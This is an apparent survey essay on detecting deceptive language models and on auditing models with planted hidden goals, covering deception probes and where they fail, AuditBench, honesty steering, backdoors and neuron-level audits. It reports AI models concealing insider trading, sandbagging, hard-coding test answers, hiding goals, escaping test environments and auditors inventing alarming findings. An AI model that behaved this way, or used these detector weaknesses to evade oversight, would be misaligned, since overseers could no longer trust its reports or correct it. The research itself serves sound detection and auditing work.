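One way to tell a habit from a tactic is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments for language models. Some cases seem easy to judge without such experiments. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

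In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of summarising some applicants more harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it was only a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

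They exclude the lower levels because developers can deal with those in other ways. Flattery, for instance, shows up in ordinary tests, and developers can train against it. But a model that reasons about its overseers might behave well in those tests.

Smith and colleagues remark that refusal has a similar ambiguity. Models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about harm or react to a trigger that often accompanies it. Kim and Kim's model, which would not explain how to blow up a balloon, was presumably reacting to a trigger. But the ambiguity matters much less for refusal, because it affects only how researchers explain the behaviour, not whether they can count it. To count a false statement as strategic deception, they have to know why the model made it, since the reason is part of the definition.

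### Role-play and changed beliefs

Chat models seldom deceive in their default role as honest assistants, so researchers often study deception by putting them in fictional situations. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether the documents are safe after a security incident. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the president that they were, but it also wrote stage directions about its ramrod posture and professional calm. MASK would label this reply dishonest. But a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't deceiving the reader, and Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

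Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. For the MASK prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. This is only suggestive, because a model may not assess whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

Smith and colleagues found another explanation for some wrong answers given under harmful framing, the set-up used in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study: the model may be openly obstructing the user rather than deceiving them. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately to disrupt their goal. A model that meant to deceive would be unlikely to admit this, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma might be trying to deceive and failing to hide it.

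Prompts can also change what a model believes, but researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count any contradiction in another as a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they asked it to pretend to be Qwen, it did not persist in the same way. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were sincere.

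For well-known facts, though, role-play seems to leave beliefs mostly in place. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B take on historical characters such as Darwin and used a probe to score how true the model represented statements to be, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model readily asserted falsehoods that the character would have believed, but their score rose by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

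These results are compatible with the Gemini experiment. The facts of astronomy appear many thousands of times in a model's training data, but the model has little evidence about which model it is, so a system prompt could plausibly change its beliefs about its identity more easily than its beliefs about astronomy. Researchers would therefore have to check each belief they use, in the context where they use it.

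### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that each is useful but insufficient.

The first approach is to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Examples of known falsehoods are easier to produce, and investigators could question a model after each test and check whether its answers are lies. But researchers would still have to know what the model believes and decide whether lines spoken in character count as false. This approach also misses deception by silence or careful wording, unless a later question forces an outright lie. Existing tests have the same gap. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on statements that are technically true but misleading.

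Labels can also come from the chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, and a detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise only the written statement. Future models may also reason without writing anything readable.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it, but then they must check that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of saying certain words. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Their own trained models are more convincing. One of them denies knowing the user's gender, but its reasoning describes the user as female, and it uses feminine endings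 when translating the user's sentences into French. Cooney and colleagues point out that demonstrating the hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so this approach can only supply lies that some existing method detects.

The fourth workaround is to study models in realistic settings, where an agent's actions may contradict its words, but such cases have more possible explanations and are often harder to label. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of deception. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence of the eight properties they examined, but they could not tell whether models were pursuing goals or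 matching patterns under artificial prompts. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite several incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments or tried to mislead people, though someone still has to work out why the agents did so.

The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise to complex ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they don't claim it will fail. A developer would need evidence that the detector generalises before pausing a deployment because of its alarm.

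How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. The argument about labels is much more damaging to the strong hope, because a detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general would be good enough for the weak one, and researchers can test that on misbehaviour without settling what the model believed.

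### Four misattributions

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) turns similar worries into experiments. A hypothetical machine tosses two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time (½ × ½), it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. A researcher who judged only the output would call the machine deceitful in those cases, although nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on anyone.

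Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that this kind of judgement can involve, and tests for them in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

**Deferred commitment** means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov asked the models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. But when the prompt had stated a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. Luo and colleagues had earlier interpreted changing answers in such a game as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift without an established choice and found that it almost vanished with one.

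**Selection misattribution** means treating an output as what the model preferred. A sampling procedure picks each word using the model's probabilities and does not always pick the most likely one. Shkolnikov showed the models a log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 situations for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those situations about one sampled answer in five was false. Ordinary sampling therefore often rules this error out. The error also seems unlikely to explain a long and consistent lie. But in the guessing game the models stuck to a randomly sampled choice about 99% of the time, so one unlikely word might sometimes commit a model to a false story.

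**Utility misattribution** means assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because of the advantage it brings. Shkolnikov tested this with a well-known scenario in which a model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives an insider tip and trades on it. Alpha's manager, Amy, then gets a report that may or may not conceal the tip. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, and in the other she knows only what the report says. With no money at stake in the answer, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

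This is the language-model version of the sceptical dog owner, and it is the best evidence in the study for something like tactical deception. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. Role-play could also explain the effect, since a character in a story would be less likely to deny something to a person who already knew it.

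Shkolnikov also told Alpha to maximise returns. If the models were pursuing that aim, the instruction should have reduced concealment when concealment lost money. On positively framed questions, it instead raised concealment by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen when concealing forfeited the gains, and by 12 and 9 points when concealing protected them. The instruction seems to have made the models act like a shady trader more than pursue profit. But Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because checks on whether the models had correctly represented the payoffs fell below standard.

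**Emergence misattribution** means concluding that a model developed a deceptive strategy on its own when the prompt or training data supplied it. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive to conceal the tip with one that also explained how to conceal it. Adding the explanation raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Giving the models only a motive was therefore far from equivalent to giving them the strategy, though the experiment does not show that models cannot devise one.

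Researchers can check the first three distinctions before labelling a reply as deceptive. The fourth, where the strategy came from, seems less relevant to detection. Everything a model does comes from its training and its prompt, so it is hard to see what experiment could show that a strategy came from anywhere else. A person who uses a confidence trick learned from a book still deceives the victim, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. The origin of a strategy matters more to claims that models develop deceptive aims of their own.

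### How well deception probes transfer

Researchers have built detectors despite these problems. The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a model simple true statements, each presented twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Because the statement was the same both times, the probe could not rely on its content. This resembles the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in the refusal study, but the label records what the experimenter asked for, not what the model was trying to do.

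Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and that it detected at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected detection rate was 73.2%. Suppose that 100 of a model's 100,000 replies are deceptive. At the corrected rate, the probe would flag 73 of them along with 999 honest replies, so more than 90% of the flagged replies would be honest.

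*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of probe on more varied lies, using ten datasets and Gemma 2 9B. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689, and on one part of MASK it was 0.374, worse than chance. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told the truth about a software fault, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. It may have been reacting to the spokesperson's failure to protect the company.

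Natarajan and colleagues then trained separate probes for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies and forgery, by changing the pair of instructions. The best single probe, which they chose on separate validation examples, raised the average from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that requires the test labels. They also generated new test sets with known types of deception. On these, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the original probe for 12.

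The matching probe reached the top three of 16 in only half the cases. Chance alone would put it there about three times in 16, so matching does help, but many probes did well on certain types whether they matched or not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that eleven kinds of refusal had different but overlapping directions. The models in the new test sets were instructed to deceive, so the results provide little evidence about unprompted deception.

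Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) got worse results with Mistral Small 3.1 24B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They tested probes on four kinds of lie, including false answers to hazardous questions and false denials of hazardous knowledge. The probes' average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, while probes trained separately on each kind of lie averaged 0.93. On the false denials, a standard linear probe scored about 0.14, which means it usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Reversing its output would have given about 0.86, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled lies of that kind.

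*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows more exactly how labels help. The researchers trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the training activations down into 100 main directions of variation and used labels from the new tests to search for a small subset that would transfer better. With 13 or 14 directions, the lower insider-trading score rose to 0.929 and the sandbagging score to 0.832, so the activations evidently contained information that carries over. When the researchers instead had a language model judge which directions looked general, without labels from the new tests, this closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging.

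### What probes may be reading instead

High probe accuracy can also mislead researchers. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a small Qwen model, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects shared a prompt template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts systematically. They had three models answer factual questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the true answers followed the assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character prompt.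 A third test set truth against obedience. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROC for four of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
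| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the model must answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the last test, and the exception scored only 0.196 on the first. They had apparently learned to recognise disobedience, which usually goes with lying because developers train models to be honest. The new probe did much better because its training data included cases where the obedient answer was false. von Klinski and colleagues expect more shortcuts remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

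They also resolve the role-play problem by counting anything that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, on the grounds that a falsehood can harm users whatever its cause. This is reasonable for a monitor that protects users from false statements. But a perfect score on their test would show that a probe detects falsehoods, including those in role-play, and not that it detects deception.

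### Whether training on simple cases is enough

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that detectors may generalise. They assembled 163,016 conversations. About half contained a false statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so anyone could check the label. They trained larger probes on this data and tested them on quite different lies. In one setting, agents did a normal task while secretly working on another. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting steps towards the secret task, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agents' actions. Performance was still improving when they ran out of training data.

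They also tested eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can deny the same goal in the same words when only one of them has it, so the text alone isn't enough to identify the lie. The probes scored 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, about 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own detectors had done far worse. Their three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 on 13 such models (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. The improvement suggests that narrow training data caused at least some of the earlier failures, which is a reason to be more optimistic about generalisation.

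But these tests only partly resemble strategic deception. The researchers told the agents to pursue the secret task. They also kept only the lies about hidden goals that a monitor could confirm from the chain of thought, so the results don't cover models that never write down what they are hiding. When they asked each model afterwards whether it had answered truthfully, the probability it gave to admitting the lie separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did (a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908). This question might work less well on a model that tried harder to conceal its goal.

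The score of 0.63 came from a model trained to underperform on mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model did not believe, in that context, that it had the hidden goal. When they added an example of the underperformance to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. They may well be right, but a low score could mean a bad probe or a wrong label, and deciding which took a separate investigation, as Smith and colleagues would have predicted. Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that they aim to detect statements the model believes to be false, not deceptive intent.

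Researchers would get better evidence by fixing a detector in advance and then testing it on deception they have identified in some other way. For example, an agent's actions might contradict its report, and it might stop concealing the truth when the recipient already knows it, as in the experiment with Amy. The honest comparison cases would need the same prompts, characters and style as the deceptive ones. The tests should include deception by omission and deception by models that nobody instructed or trained to deceive. A detector that passed these tests could still fail on a more capable model, but its success would be hard to explain as detection of a template or of disobedience.

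Success on refusal shows only that a simple method can find a useful direction when the labels are good and the behaviour has a consistent internal cause. Both conditions are in doubt for deception. Smith and colleagues illustrate the doubt about the second with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks (moves that unblock another piece's line of attack). The program may have no internal feature for these attacks, because they result from its general search for a good move. Deception might likewise result from general planning, with nothing distinctive for a probe to detect. A consistent internal cause is less surprising for refusal, because developers train it directly.

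The refusal direction transferred well between most of the languages Wang and colleagues tested, but researchers could confirm this because a refusal is easy to recognise once translated. The main refusal result was also about controlling behaviour, while a monitor needs to detect it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that, for deception, success at one does not guarantee success at the other, so even a direction that made a model more or less deceptive might not reveal when the model is deceiving someone.

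## Audits of models with planted goals and hidden behaviours

In an alignment audit, an investigator gets a model and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it. That is less to go on than in the tests of deception probes, where researchers started with a statement they already knew to be false.

### What makes goals hard to study

Unlike a refusal, which is complete in a single reply, a goal is a pattern across many replies, each of which may look ordinary. Suppose a model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. When a user asks about a gas pipeline, it might give the Russian case a little more space than the others, as a careful human writer also might. To see the slant, an investigator would have to compare the model's answers on many disputes, and one who hasn't thought of geopolitics won't do that. The model may never mention the slant, even in its chain of thought.

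As with deception, several explanations can fit the same replies but predict different behaviour in other cases. A model that praises a weak essay might be trying to please the user or to earn a high score from its graders. If it learned that the graders now prefer harsh criticism, it should become harsh only if its goal is the score. Saying that a model has a goal therefore means predicting its behaviour in untested cases, whereas a refusal rate can simply describe the prompts tested.

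If an auditor reports that an ordinary model, such as a commercial chatbot, has no hidden goal, there is no known answer to check the report against. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a goal or behaviour in a model themselves, then giving the model to auditors who don't know what was planted.

### A hidden objective and four teams

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on text describing supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited other flaws described in that text, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. This is good evidence that they had planted something like a goal, because memorised habits would not have extended to the new cases.

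In one auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model. The game therefore can't show how much the internal methods contributed on their own.

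Later work found more evidence that interpretability tools help with audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Auditing agents that could read these descriptions did better than baseline agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data. Another Anthropic tool, the J-lens, translates activations into words the model might go on to say. When applied to the model from the four-team game, it produced "reward" and "bias" on prompts unrelated to the hidden objective, so traces of the objective were present in at least this model even when it wasn't relevant.

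### AuditBench

A human team can't audit the same model twice, because the team knows the answer after the first attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent to audit 56 models, built with 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are conspicuous, such as flattering every user or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as inventing citations on AI safety topics or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

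The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The milder method was to train on replies with the confessions edited out. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

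The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Ten guesses is generous, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the scores do not measure false alarms.

There were 13 tool configurations. In one, the agent could only chat with the model and set its system prompt. Four others added a black-box tool, which needs no access to activations:

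- prefilling, where the agent writes the first words of the model's reply;
- user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own;
- text completion, where the model continues plain text with no chat format;
- summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the model.

Three more configurations used scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The last five gave the agent a white-box tool, which reads or changes activations. Two used steering vectors and one used a sparse autoencoder. Another used the logit lens, which shows which words the model would produce if it stopped at a middle layer, and the last used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

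| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but its success rate differed greatly between the two kinds of training. On models trained from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained from conversations. Models trained from plain documents tend to produce similar documents when asked to continue plain text, so some of the success on those models probably comes from recovering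 the training material.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with the milder training against confession. The agent's success rate on these models averaged 46.9% with white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average than chat alone. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training, 9 of the 12 added tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

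However, outputs are not always enough to reveal a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect in conversation than indiscriminate flattery because it may look like a lack of ability.

### When evidence does not help the investigator

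Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It matters for interpretability because researchers usually test whether a method's output contains the right information, not whether anyone reaches the right conclusion from it.

One cause was that the agent often didn't use the tools it had. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions did better with the same techniques because the helper model supplied the variety that the agent's own attempts lacked.

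The agent also had trouble turning clues into a hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes a programming problem's tests by hard-coding the answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tried a problem that was impossible to solve honestly. The features are easy to recognise as relevant once the planted behaviour is known, but the agent had to find that behaviour among all the things that might be wrong with a model.

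A similar clue did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent found the scepticism in 1 run of 16. With the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. For the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing the model's feedback to people from different companies.

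A more skilful investigator could close some of this gap. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to audit models with behaviours planted in their system prompts. The trained model matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their auditing measures, and the skill transferred to AuditBench models. The best auditor learned to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the replies, instead of pressing for a confession.

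When Rosu and Wang rewarded the auditor for how alarming its findings were, or only for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. False alarms stayed rare only when training included models with nothing planted. AuditBench has no such models, so a tool that encouraged wild guesses could score well on it.

### Honesty steering

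Honesty steering is the AuditBench technique closest to the method used in refusal research. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of the 56 models on two transcripts that differed only in the final reply, one honest and one deceptive. They subtracted one activation from the other at the last token and added the result at every token of later conversations. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% with chat alone to 22.3% with steering, even though it saw a normal reply alongside every steered one and could in principle have ignored the steering.

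The steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The agent then noticed the difference between the two replies and wasted effort on the false lead. Similarly, when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, the model warned that yoga was dangerous. That mistake was obvious because people know yoga is fairly safe. An auditor doesn't already know what a model's hidden goal is, so they can't easily tell a true confession from one the steering produced.

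The method transferred poorly here, but this is weak evidence against difference in means in general. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts of each kind, while the honesty vector came from a single pair of replies, so it would also pick up anything else that differed between them. The other steering vector in AuditBench used the same subtraction, but compared openings that tend to draw out a confession with bland ones such as an offer to help, averaged over a handful of examples. That vector was one of the two strongest white-box tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried the persona vectors method, which did worse than both steering vectors in preliminary tests.

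Steering also did badly against backdoors, which the single-direction paper had proposed to examine next. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off planted backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used for a probe to detect backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would not need to search for the backdoor. They were concerned about backdoors partly because of refusal research. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have names containing "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction, and a malicious uploader could add a backdoor at the same time.

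### Single neurons as an auditing tool

In November 2026, Anthropic published more encouraging results from studying individual neurons, a simpler unit of analysis. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back. It therefore acts like a small steering vector that the model applies to itself, with a strength that depends on the context. Researchers had mostly given up on analysing neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated inputs.

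Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John", which is the author's name and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

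Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, audited fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the test used 68 small sets of weight changes that can be added to a model, 63 of them from public sources. Of the 68, 58 contained hidden behaviours and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of evidence, making 174 audits per set.

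| Evidence given to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Internal evidence therefore added 35 points, 14 of them from neurons. The auditor with neuron readings did better than one without them on 31 of the 68 models and worse on only 1. One hidden behaviour was to bring up Israeli food, but only when the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

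This result does not necessarily contradict AuditBench, where black-box tools beat white-box ones, because the two studies tested different things. Shone and Dunlap's auditor could see what fine-tuning had changed, while AuditBench's white-box tools examined only the altered model. Their auditor was also much more capable than Haiku 4.5. The matter remains unsettled because the 40% baseline included nothing like AuditBench's scaffolded tools, which try many varied prompts on a model and might or might not have found 2027 by chance.

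Shone and Dunlap also studied models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网, 14 of 23 such models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before. Two of the methods shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

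This closely resembles the refusal result. In both cases, developers had trained a model to withhold something, and cancelling one direction undid much of the training. The similarity suggests that a simple structure may be common when models are trained to hold back on a recognisable topic. These experiments give little reason to expect the same structure for a goal that a model pursues across many topics.

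### Whether planted behaviours are too easy or too odd

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give the strongest reason to distrust success on planted behaviours. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same random text, which was unrelated to the fine-tuning, and took the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. This is the difference-in-means method applied to two models instead of two sets of prompts. When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data in format and content.

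An agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the model, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. Fine-tuning on a single subject would not train the model to recognise when that subject is irrelevant, so traces of it would appear even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces.

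The AuditBench results fit this explanation. The models trained on conversations had also seen ordinary chats, and they were harder to audit than those trained on documents about PRISM-4. But the two groups' training data also differed in form and amount, so mixing in ordinary chats may not be the cause. The objection applies more strongly to the neuron audit, which relied on comparing narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. A developer could similarly compare a new model with an earlier stage of its training, but ordinary training changes a model in thousands of ways at once, nearly all of them harmless, and an unwanted goal would be one change among them.

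In other respects, planted behaviours may be unrealistically hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess when auditors tried to draw the behaviour out, and a model that acquired a goal by accident might have had no such training. A natural goal might also influence far more of a model's conduct than a taste for Israeli food in 2027, which would give an auditor more to notice. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so the success rate on planted behaviours is a poor estimate of the chance of catching a natural one. These audits are more useful for comparing tools, though the ranking of the tools changed with the training method.

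### Refusal and planted goals as model systems

Refusal and planted goals have opposite weaknesses as test cases. Refusal comes from the training developers give commercial models, so findings about it at least apply to something that exists outside the laboratory. But unlike a hidden goal, it is usually visible and complete in one reply. A planted goal can be concealed, conditional and spread over many conversations, but researchers instil it through a short course of training designed for that purpose.

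Alcoholism researchers' criteria for induced addiction in rats and mice, which include whether an animal will work for alcohol as well as drink it, suggest a way to judge planted goals. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did, and that training had made the models much less likely to confess to it. These checks are useful, but they correspond only to showing that the animal drinks. The equivalent of working for alcohol would be a model pursuing its goal by new means, even when this hinders its other aims.

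The model from the four-team game gave some evidence of having a goal, since it exploited flaws that it had only read about. Most of the AuditBench behaviours would not give such evidence. Flattery, or a tone that grows peppier as the conversation goes on, could be a habit that serves no goal. Two of the 14 behaviours are more like goals: loyalty to Russia and a wish for users to become emotionally attached. But even for these, the auditor scored by describing the behaviour and did not have to predict what the model would do next. An agent could therefore get full marks on AuditBench without showing that it can find a goal. A stricter test would give the auditor's description to someone else and ask them to predict the model's choices in situations that neither the auditor nor the training had covered.

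An unintended behaviour that emerged in ordinary training, and that the developers later traced to its cause, would combine the strengths of a natural origin and a known answer. However, the developers would have to find the cause before anyone could use the case to test methods for finding it.

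## Case reports from frontier models

Most of the evidence that internal methods help with real frontier models resembles a medical case report, which describes one patient's illness and treatment. Such a report can show that a treatment helped once, but not how often it would fail.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

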